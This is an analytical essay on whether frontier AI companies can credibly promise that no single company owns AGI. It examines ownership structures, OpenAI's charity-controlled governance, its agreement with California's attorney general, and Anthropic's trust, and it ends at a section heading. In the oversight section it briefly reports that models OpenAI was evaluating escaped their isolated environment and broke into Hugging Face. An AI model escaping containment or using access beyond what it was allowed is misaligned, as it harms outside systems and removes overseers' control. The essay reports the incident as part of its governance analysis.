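# Can a frontier AI company credibly promise general intelligence that no single company owns?

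## What the pledge says and what would make it believable

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Companies define it differently, and some contracts depend on the definition. Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Some of them have made a public pledge that AGI should benefit everyone and that no single company should own or control it.

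The same companies raise very large amounts of private capital. Investors who buy shares in a frontier developer get a claim on what it earns from its models and, if the shares carry votes, some say in how it is run. This is in tension with the pledge but does not yet contradict it. Whether the two are compatible depends on exactly what the companies have promised and whether anyone could hold them to it.

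### The main statements

OpenAI wrote the best-known version of the pledge in its 2018 Charter. It gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". It also promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project.

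A fiduciary must by law put another person's interests before their own. A trustee is one example, and the beneficiary of a trust can normally sue a trustee who breaches that duty. Humanity cannot bring a lawsuit itself, and OpenAI named nobody in the Charter who could sue on humanity's behalf. The Charter also has no measure of benefit and no test for when a concentration of power becomes undue. Its definition of AGI depends on a system outperforming people at "most" valuable work, but it contains no procedure for deciding when that has happened.

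Eight years later, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five principles for OpenAI. Altman described two possible futures, one in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) and one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way", and he preferred the second. Under democratization, he wrote that key decisions about AI should be made "via democratic processes" and not by AI laboratories alone. This goes further than the Charter because it concerns who decides as well as who gains. However, Altman did not specify which decisions are key, who would vote on them, or in what forum. Under his last principle, adaptability, OpenAI may also revise its positions, but it promises to be transparent about when, how and why they change. He gave the example of a period in which the company might trade some of its users' empowerment for more resilience against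 AI's risks.

That is candid, and it may well be sensible for a technology nobody can forecast, but it is a weaker kind of promise. In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) compared the new principles with the 2018 text and found the company less focused on AGI and more on spreading its products widely. She also quoted Altman's personal blog, where he likened AGI to a ring of power and argued that the answer was "for no one to have the ring".

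The phrase closest to a promise about ownership appears in *Built for broad benefit*, a plan by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist published on 8 June 2026 (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The plan rejects a future in which a few institutions "control most of the capability and most of the upside", and concludes that "this transformation should belong to everyone". Capability and upside correspond roughly to control and profit, so the plan addresses the right things, but it does not say that a model, a company or a share should belong to everyone. None of its three goals for OpenAI (an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and a personal AGI for every person on Earth) requires any change in who owns or governs OpenAI. The plan does call for an international organisation through which the world could slow frontier development when needed, but does not explain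 how OpenAI would come under its authority.

The plan appeared alongside OpenAI's announcement of a planned stock-market listing, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Critics can make too much of the timing, since a listing usually gives a company more owners. But the new owners buy shares expecting a return, and they may oppose any plan to give the gains away.

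Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive of Meta, published *The AI Future Is for Everyone* in *The Wall Street Journal* on 28 July 2026 (Zuckerberg, 2026). He attacked the view that the dangers of AI make "an extreme concentration of power" the only safe course (quoted in Fox Business, *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed*). He argued that history gives little reason to hope that an absolute power will provide for everyone out of benevolence. He said the defining question about superintelligence was "who will have access to it" (quoted in Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*, 2026).

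Zuckerberg developed the reasoning in a longer essay of 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argued, that person would win in court even with a bad case, but if everyone had one, trials would become fairer than they are now. He made the same argument about computer security and business competition. The argument seems right as a case against one person holding the technology alone, but it addresses the supplier less. If a single firm employed every litigant's lawyer, most people would want to know a good deal about that firm, even if it shared out the lawyers evenly. Zuckerberg offered partial answers: a private mode in which Meta cannot see a user's information, agents that serve the user's goals over the company's, and several frontier laboratories checking one another. But the essay's central phrase, "widely distributed",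 describes use of the technology, and he left open who should own or govern it.

### Five meanings of ownership

These statements are more similar in sentiment than in subject. "No single company should own it" can mean at least five different things, and a company can honour one while ignoring the others.

1. Dispersed cash-flow rights: many people hold the entitlement to a share of the profits or of the company's value.
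2. Dispersed control rights: no one person or group can, alone, appoint and remove directors, approve major decisions and amend the rules.
3. Open access: anyone can use the technology or, in a stronger version, obtain a copy of it.
4. Shared benefits: the gains reach people who own no shares, for example through grants, taxes or public dividends.
5. Several rival developers: more than one company reaches AGI, so that none has it to itself.

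Meta shows that one person can control a company while holding a small claim on its profits. It has two kinds of share, one carrying a single vote and the other ten. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter urging Meta's shareholders to demand fuller disclosure of voting results, put Zuckerberg's holding at roughly 14% of the economic interest and about 61% of the votes, so he can outvote the investors who hold the other 86%. The Treasurer estimates that holders of a majority of the one-vote shares backed a proposal to phase out the two-class structure, but it failed. That estimate comes from a campaign letter and assumes that Zuckerberg voted all his ten-vote shares as management recommended, though the assumption is reasonable.

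In the August essay, Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta is "founder-controlled" and wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta would therefore give its independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to check each release against them. This commitment is more definite than anything in OpenAI's June plan. But Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes, so he can ordinarily replace directors who displease him.

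Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has separated voting rights from economic rights even more sharply. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, an account of the prospectus for the company's share offering, describes a single share, to be held by a company belonging to the seven founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic rights. Another share lets a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elect and remove a majority of the board. Each founder also holds between 3.6% and 3.7% of the ordinary stock before the offering, according to a companion article in Financial Express, so most of the money will go to people who have little say in the company's decisions.

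OpenAI has a similar separation, with a charity in control. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the OpenAI Foundation's stake at 26% when the company's restructuring closed in October 2025, with Microsoft at roughly 27% and current and former employees and investors at 47%. The Foundation nevertheless appoints every director of the for-profit company. OpenAI therefore fails the test of dispersed control. A defender of the structure would reply that it should fail, because spreading votes among the shareholders would hand the company to people who want profits. The five meanings can conflict, which is their most awkward feature. A company that disperses its control rights may weaken the one body whose job is to share the benefits.

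Holding wealth for the public is different from paying it out. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reported that the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares at the end of 2025, and made about $41 million in grants that year. The grants equal about one four-thousandth of the holdings. It would be unfair to read much into this ratio, since the Foundation had held its stake in this form for only two months and shares in an unlisted company are not cash.

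Access is the meaning the companies favour in their own statements, and it is the furthest from ownership in the ordinary sense. Altman and Pachocki opened their June plan with electricity reaching rural American towns in the 1920s. The comparison also illustrates the gap between access and ownership, though they may not have intended it to, because a household that joined the grid got light and refrigeration but no share in the power company. Access to AI is weaker when a person uses a model through a company's service, because the company can raise the price, change the product or cut the person off. It is stronger with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run under the terms of a licence, because the company cannot recall the copies. The promises in the August essay are mostly of the weaker kind. They include free versions for billions of people, an auction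 for those who want to pay for more computing power, and the release of "some" open models.

The last meaning is rivalry. In its statement of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI hoped for an industry in which many companies succeed rather than a "sole winner". Five developers, each controlled by one founder, would satisfy that hope but leave AGI with five people. A single laboratory owned by the world's governments would not satisfy it, though it might do well on every other meaning.

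### The legal forms

Several of these arrangements rest on the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's for-profit company has been one since October 2025. OpenAI describes the form as "required to advance its stated mission". The directors' legal duty, however, is to balance these interests, and because the law sets no weights, directors who heavily favour profit can usually say that they did so. Delaware, where both companies are incorporated, allows only shareholders with a minimum holding to sue over the balance, so members of the public have no claim under that duty.

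A charity, by contrast, has no owners. Its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose, and nobody may take the surplus as profit. Charity control means that a charity holds the decisive rights in a business. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the restructuring, gave the Foundation and the for-profit company the same mission and confirmed that the Foundation controls the business. Through special voting rights, the Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time. This control is legally real, but how the Foundation's directors use it depends on who they are and what they want.

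If a charity's directors neglect its purpose, complaints go to the attorney general, the chief legal officer of an American state. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors, and the people it is meant to help are usually too many and too scattered to have a right to sue, so the law has the attorney general supervise charities on the public's behalf. An attorney general can investigate, go to court to protect charitable assets and, in serious cases, seek the removal of directors. OpenAI's charity is supervised by the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it works. When OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, it attributed the decision partly to discussions with both offices, and an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025 then attached conditions to the restructuring. Because this supervision applies to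 charitable assets, an attorney general has no comparable power to enforce promises about AGI made by a developer with no charity in its structure.

### Credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise that others can rely on because breaking it would be impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. The idea comes largely from the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can gain by giving up their own freedom of action. He imagined a buyer who wants to convince a seller that he will pay no more than $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Saying so won't convince the seller, since any buyer would say it. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to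 him, so his limit is real and the seller can believe it.

The bet works only because the buyer would lose more by forfeiting it than he would gain by giving way, and because somebody else can collect the forfeit. If the buyer could cancel the bet, the seller would be right to ignore it. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits for the same reason. A company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract, because others would have little reason to rely on its promises.

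In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), a paper on economic policy, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a plan can be the best one when a government announces it but no longer the best once other people have acted on it. Patents are one of their examples. To encourage invention, a government promises inventors a temporary monopoly. Once an invention exists, the public would be better off if everyone could copy it immediately, so the government has a reason to break its promise. Inventors who foresee this invent less. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government may do better by binding itself to a rule than by choosing the best policy each time.

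The pledge has the same structure. Early on, a developer that promises to share AGI can attract donors, some goodwill from regulators, and researchers who would not work for an ordinary company. It has to share AGI only later, when the technology is close and keeping it is worth more than ever. By then the researchers have done much of their work. Founders who were sincere in 2018 could still find, with AGI within reach and investors to answer to, that the promise no longer looks like the best course. So evidence of the founders' sincerity, which defenders of the companies often produce, is less reassuring than it seems.

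A simple condition captures when a self-interested company would keep its word:

*p × F ≥ G*

Here *G* is what the company gains by breaking the pledge, *p* is the probability that someone enforces it, and *F* is the penalty if they do. The pledge holds when the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. If the gain is $50 billion and the chance of enforcement is 20%, both illustrative figures, the penalty must be at least $50 billion divided by 0.2, or $250 billion. OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion when the restructuring closed, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company, so the penalty would have to be at least about half the company's value.

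| Chance of enforcement | Penalty needed to offset a $50 billion gain |
|---|---|
| 10% | $500 billion |
| 20% | $250 billion |
| 50% | $100 billion |
| 80% | $62.5 billion |

A court seems very unlikely to order the sums in the upper rows, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Raising the chance of enforcement looks more promising than raising the penalty. Enforcement requires that an outsider notice the breach, that someone with the right to act do so, and that the action succeed. If the chances of these steps are 80%, 50% and 50%, the chance of enforcement is 20%, as in the example. Making it certain that outsiders notice would raise that chance only to 25%, because the other two steps could still fail.

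The penalty could take forms other than a fine. A court might order the company to give up what it gained, and that loss counts towards the $250 billion. Employees might resign or customers might leave. Directors might lose their seats, which could matter more to them than a fine, since shareholders would pay the fine for the directors' decision.

People often keep promises they could profitably break, and a sense of honour can help deter a breach. But outsiders cannot measure that sense of honour, and the people who have it may not be running the company when the promise falls due. Also, if AGI is worth what its developers suggest, the company's gain from keeping it for itself could exceed any penalty it could pay. The promise would then have to meet the other half of the definition, which requires an arrangement that makes breach impossible, or at least takes the decision away from those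 who would profit from it.

### Five questions for any arrangement

The condition yields five questions to put to any structure, contract or law that claims to make the pledge binding.

1. Is the promise specific? Nobody can assign a probability or a penalty to a breach that nobody can identify. "Should belong to everyone" fails here. "The Foundation appoints all the directors" passes.
2. Who can see a breach? Published accounts and share registers are open to anyone who cares to look. Decisions about training and releasing models happen inside the company, and an outsider may learn of them late or never.
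3. Who can enforce it? The answer has to be a person or body with a legal right to act, the money to do so, and some reason to want to.
4. What does breach cost, and who bears the cost? The comparison is with the gain from breach at the time of the breach, which may be far larger than it was when the company made the promise.
5. Who can amend the rules? If the company can rewrite the promise by itself, it need never break it.

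Meta's promise about model releases is fairly specific. Independent directors would approve the safety criteria and review each release against them. Outsiders could see a breach only if Meta published the criteria and the reviews, and Zuckerberg did not promise to publish either. The directors could enforce the promise by refusing a release, but Zuckerberg named no penalty if Meta went ahead regardless. Nothing in his essay would stop Meta from withdrawing the directors' new power, and he holds a majority of the shareholder votes.

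## The case for a charity that controls the company

OpenAI has made its promises harder to withdraw than Meta's by putting a charity in control of the company and signing an agreement that it cannot end without the consent of California's attorney general. The first argument for this arrangement is financial.

Donors do not pay for frontier AI. OpenAI's nonprofit received $4,433 in contributions in 2024, according to its tax return, down from about $5 million the year before. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), the company is on track to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. The comparison is a little unfair, because few people give to a charity whose subsidiary can sell shares, but no appeal to donors would close a gap of that size.

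On this view, a charity that turned investors away would be unable to keep up with its competitors, and AGI would then belong to companies that owe the public nothing, so the charity does better to control a company that can sell shares and to hold some of those shares itself. Before its restructuring closed, OpenAI described this arrangement and said it expected the charity's stake to exceed $100 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Under the earlier structure, which capped investors' returns and left the excess to the nonprofit, much of the public's share would have come only after AGI had made other people very rich.

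The rest of the argument is legal. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). This supervision has already changed the outcome once. OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business but dropped the plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened.

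The charity's stake also grew. In January 2025, the stake under discussion was reportedly worth $30 billion, roughly 9% to 19% of the company, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of lawyers, campaigners and a former employee who had criticised the conversion. The charity ended up with 26%. The group still thinks the restructuring ran against the charity's mission, but calls the result a substantial improvement on the original proposal.

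### Two kinds of share

The Foundation's power over the board comes from Class N stock, which only it holds. These shares are separate from its 26% of the ordinary stock, which is the source of its wealth.

Only the Foundation can appoint directors, but other shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain cites the certificate of incorporation, the document that creates a Delaware company and sets the rights of its shares. Under it, shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, although those other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries one vote, the Foundation's 26% stake makes dismissal without its support difficult, because about nine in ten of the remaining shares would have to vote in favour. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

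The Foundation also has a warrant, which OpenAI says gives it the right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI did not disclose how many shares the Foundation could receive.

Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and Fortune (2025) reported that it also keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, including any models that reach AGI, a milestone that an independent panel of experts must now verify. So even if the Foundation controls OpenAI perfectly, a second company has a right to use what OpenAI builds, which disperses AGI only in that two companies would have it.

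### The October 2025 agreement, clause by clause

The agreement, published as the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), has 28 clauses, and they vary a good deal in strength.

Clauses 2, 3 and 7 deal with control. Clause 2 confirms the Foundation's sole power to appoint the company's directors, and its power to remove them, for as long as it holds its Class N shares. It leaves the decision to give those shares up to the Foundation's own board. Clause 3 gives the company and the charity an identical mission. Clause 7 lists what the company may not do without the Foundation's written approval:

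- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or (with an exception for one existing class) create other shares with a vote on directors;
- rewrite its rules to the particular harm of the Class N holder.

These clauses protect the Foundation from the company. They do little to protect the mission from a Foundation board that wanted to let go.

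Clause 8 requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on "safety and security issues". Suppose a finished model would earn $5 billion in its first year but could also break into hospital networks. An ordinary PBC board could weigh the $5 billion against the danger, but OpenAI's board would have to ignore the money.

The agreement does not define safety and security, except to include everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example. The rule also doesn't seem to cover the choices that matter most to the pledge. Whether a model is safe to release is clearly a safety question, but what it costs, who gets it first and where the profits go look like ordinary business decisions, on which the directors go back to balancing.

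Clauses 9 to 11 set out the committee's powers. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and a contract must give it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but may attend every board meeting and receives what the directors receive. OpenAI must give the attorney general the contract and notify him before materially changing the committee's authority. The public has seen neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders don't know exactly what the committee can block.

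Clause 13 requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The clause is useful because it helps address the obvious complaint about the committee, that a few part-time directors cannot supervise thousands of engineers.

Several clauses concern the directors. Clause 5 restates their duty to the charity, its mission and its public beneficiaries. Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to have a second director, in addition to Kolter, serve only on the Foundation's board. Clause 15 requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board judge whether a relationship compromises a director's independence. Clause 16 requires conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees for audit and risk, pay, and nominations. Clause 21 requires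 directors who sit on both boards to take yearly training in their separate duties, partly from the company's compliance chief.

Clauses 17 to 20 require an annual public report on progress towards the mission. They also give the attorney general quarterly meetings with senior company staff and twice-yearly meetings with Foundation directors. He must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to certain changes, and the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete. He may hire experts to review the changes at the Foundation's expense. However, the agreement gives him no power to veto them. If he objects, he has three weeks to persuade the Foundation or find grounds for going to court.

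| Decision | Who makes it | What California's attorney general receives beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the company's directors | The Foundation | Nothing |
| Halt a model's release | The Safety and Security Committee | Nothing |
| Materially change the committee's authority | The Foundation | Notice, with no fixed period |
| Change the company's mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
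| Transfer control of the company | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| Weaken the Class N shares | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days' notice |
| Move either headquarters out of California | OpenAI, with the Foundation's consent | 21 days' notice |

Other promises are looser. OpenAI has promised to keep its headquarters in California, so far as its mission and its directors' duties allow (clause 1), to use its charitable assets for their purpose (clause 6) and to continue reducing risks to teenagers and others (clause 12). Clause 4 requires the company to publish the 2018 Charter, while Delaware's parallel condition goes further and requires it to use the Charter's principles to carry out the mission. But the Charter is not part of the certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain concludes that the Charter's promise to stop competing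 with another project and assist it does not legally bind the company.

In return, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete (clause 22). He keeps all his other rights (clause 28), and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco (clause 24). The agreement can be ended only by both parties together (clause 27), so OpenAI cannot rewrite this promise by itself, which is more than most developers can claim. However, the agreement sets no fine for a breach, so a court would decide the penalty.

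### How dilution separates control from benefit

A company that sells new shares reduces the percentage held by every existing owner who does not buy any. This is dilution. Suppose that each year OpenAI issues new shares amounting to 10% of the enlarged company, and the Foundation buys none. Its stake shrinks by a tenth each time, and after five years it is

*26% × 0.9⁵ ≈ 15.4%*

The Class N shares still carry the right to appoint every director, because clause 7 stops the company from giving that right to anyone else without the Foundation's approval. But the Foundation's control weakens slightly as its ordinary stake shrinks, because fewer of the other shareholders need to agree to dismiss a director.

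| After | Foundation's share of the company's value | Share of other holders' votes needed to dismiss a director |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 26.0% | 90% |
| 1 year | 23.4% | 87% |
| 2 years | 21.1% | 84% |
| 3 years | 19.0% | 82% |
| 4 years | 17.1% | 80% |
| 5 years | 15.4% | 79% |

Dilution need not make the Foundation poorer, because new investors who pay a fair price add cash that raises the company's value. If the company started at $500 billion and its share price did not change, five such rounds would raise its value to about $847 billion, and the Foundation's 15.4% would still be worth $130 billion. But for each further $100 billion the company gained in value, the Foundation's stake would gain about $15 billion instead of $26 billion. Those later gains are nearly all that matters for a pledge to share the wealth from a technology that does not exist yet.

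The assumption of 10% a year is reasonable. Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI secured $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If the Foundation bought none of it, that round alone would have cut its 26% stake to about 22.6%.

Conversely, the Foundation could apparently sell all its ordinary stock, give away the proceeds and still choose the board, because Clause 2 ties the power to appoint directors to the Class N shares alone.

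For now the Foundation has both control of the company and a stake in it, and people disagree about whether that is a strength. OpenAI says the stake aligns incentives, since the charity gains as the company grows. But the charity is also supposed to stop the company when growth is dangerous. If halting a model cut the company's value by a tenth, the Foundation's shares, worth about $140 billion at the end of 2025, would lose about $14 billion, more than 300 times what it gave away that year. Clause 8 forbids the committee to consider that loss. Not For Private Gain raises particular concern about the warrant, which rewards a tenfold rise in the share price and might tilt the committee towards speed. A foundation with no stake would judge more freely, but it would have no share of the gains to pass on, and OpenAI's case depends on the Foundation having both control and a stake.

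### The first year of oversight

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had held up others by asking for more information. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he also said that nobody had pushed back. This is the chair's account of his own committee, and outsiders do not know which models he meant or why the committee wanted them delayed. Still, he gave it in court, and a committee that existed only for show would probably not have delayed anything.

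A harder test came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was evaluating had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. It is not known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation.

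Not For Private Gain also found no public sign that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it has hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant something narrower. But clause 9 gives the nonprofit's committee a right of approval over safety, and clause 13 lets the Foundation demand the people it needs to exercise that right, so the agreement is not at fault if the Foundation has not asked for them.

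OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on AI safety, as the second Foundation-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. Clause 14 refers to a "current" director serving only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano was new, so on a strict reading he might not qualify. But Delaware's version requires only that two directors serve solely on that board, and the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard that critics of the company published a year after the agreement, accepts that his appointment met the requirement. It still grades the result as the bare minimum, since only two of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on its board alone and the other nine sit on both boards.

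Another criticism, made in the *OpenAI Report Card*, is that OpenAI quietly dropped explicit references to safety from its mission during the restructuring. The mission description on the charity's earlier tax returns included the word "safely", and the 2024 return omitted it. Not For Private Gain nevertheless rates OpenAI as compliant with clause 3, which ties the mission to the charity's certificate of incorporation. The Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the "safe development and distribution" of AGI. The edit therefore seems to have changed a description but not the legal duty. Clause 8 also does more for safety than the word did, though OpenAI's decision to delete it remains odd, since nobody required the change.

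### What the Foundation has given away

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with $167 billion in shares and share rights. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that this made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants in 2025, more than five times the $7.6 million it gave in 2024.

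The Foundation made a larger promise in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience" (protection against AI's harms) without giving a time frame. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) described its first senior hires, including Jacob Trefethen, an experienced funder of medical research, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. In May the Foundation pledged $250 million for workers and economies disrupted by AI.

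By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. Measured by commitments, it had met its March pledge about four months early.

Spending $1 billion a year, about 0.6% of the foundation's holdings, may not be enough. American law requires private foundations to distribute roughly 5% of their assets each year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but if it were, it would have to distribute more than $8 billion a year. At the present rate, the $25 billion would take 25 years to spend. Not For Private Gain argues that this pace is hard to reconcile with Altman's forecast, in a recent interview, that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

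The Foundation's defenders can fairly reply that much of its wealth exists on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy points out. A new charity that tried to give away $8 billion in its first year would also probably waste a good deal of it. But patience is harder to defend for a charity whose leaders think the world will change within a year or two, and the slow start suggests that the announced "path to major resources before AGI arrives" has been hard to use.

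### Directors on both sides

The critics' main complaint is that the two boards overlap. Assuming a simple majority decides, the Foundation needs six of its eleven votes to dismiss the company's directors. Even if Kolter and Christiano both voted to do so, four of the other nine would have to vote against a board they sit on. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the Foundation was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

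OpenAI responds that shared directors keep the mission and the business moving together and "avoid fragmented governance". Critics usually give this argument too little credit. Directors who learn about a company second-hand supervise it badly, and OpenAI had reason to fear a board at odds with its business after the nonprofit's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and then took him back. But the charity needs a veto because its interests can diverge from the company's, and when they do, the same nine people have to represent both.

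Some directors also have money in companies that deal with OpenAI. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit, the *OpenAI Report Card* alleges "a pattern of self-dealing". It lists these cases:

- Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the agreement. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in it.
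- Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman's stake is worth about $1.7 billion, was in talks to sell power to OpenAI.
- Sierra, an AI company that Taylor runs, is one of OpenAI's business partners.

Not For Private Gain adds that David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

OpenAI describes every director except Altman as independent. This is right by a narrow definition, since he is the only one who works for the company. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, answering a petition against its plans, OpenAI (2025) said it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked what would preserve the Foundation's independence.

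The holdings show that conflicts of interest exist, but not that any director voted for a bad contract in order to profit from it. Companies routinely deal with businesses in which a director has a stake, and the usual safeguard is that the director declares the interest and stays out of the decision. Knowing whether directors did so when OpenAI dealt with Cerebras or Helion would settle much of the dispute. Clause 16 requires a conflict-of-interest policy, but Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI has not disclosed its details, and clause 15 lets the company's directors judge one another's independence. A board that had done nothing wrong would have much to gain from publishing the policy and the record of which directors stood aside.

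### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI's expected stock market listing has kept moving later. In May 2026 the company was reportedly aiming for September, but by September the reported target was 2027 or sooner. At the start of December OpenAI was still raising money privately, seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, according to the Macedonian site Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*.

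A stock market listing would let the Foundation sell shares on the open market, subject to any restrictions on early sales. The defence that the Foundation's wealth exists only on paper would then lose most of its force. The public would also see audited accounts and disclosures about directors' dealings.

A stock market listing would also let more shareholders sue. In Delaware, shareholders who want to sue over how a PBC balances their interests against its other duties must hold at least 2% of its shares, which is $25 billion of stock at a $1.25 trillion valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. A pension fund that cares about OpenAI's mission could then sue, but so could a hedge fund that thinks the company spends too much on it.

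A stock market listing need not change who controls OpenAI. Stock exchanges accept companies whose public shareholders cannot outvote one holder, such as Meta with its two classes of share, so the Class N shares could survive a listing intact. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm in its first annual report, due that autumn, that these shares and the committee's contractual rights would both survive. The answer matters because a share sale does not by itself require 21 days' notice to California's attorney general. That notice would be required only if the listing came with a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights. Delaware's condition is broader and requires advance notice of any significant change in corporate governance.

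## The case for founders and an independent trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, while OpenAI was still raising money privately. Anthropic's seven founders share power with a small group of trustees, and no charity controls the company. The prospectus it filed on 26 October sets out the terms of this arrangement.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) notes that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, so directors tend to put shareholders' financial interests first. That does little harm when everyone the company affects can bargain with it, as customers and suppliers can. But a town whose water supply fails because an attacker used an AI model has no contract with the model's developer. Public benefit corporation status lets directors consider the town's interests, but it gives nobody acting for the town a way to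 hold them to account. Anthropic therefore gave the power to choose most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Trustees like these have their own weakness, because they are part-time outsiders supervising people who know far more than they do. The founders know the company better than anyone, but they own a good deal of it. In the prospectus, Anthropic called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The founders left OpenAI in 2020, have stayed together since, and have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The case for combining the two groups is that the founders' votes stop investors from forcing the company to chase revenue, while the trustees can replace most of the board if the founders start chasing it themselves.

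Suppose Anthropic held back a finished model for six months while its competitors released theirs, and its share price fell by 40%. At a company with one vote per share, a hedge fund could buy stock, persuade the other shareholders to replace the board, and have the model on sale by the next quarter. At Anthropic, the fund would lose that vote even if every outside shareholder sided with it. The fund would also struggle to claim it had been misled, because Anthropic warned in its prospectus of decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

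### The trustees

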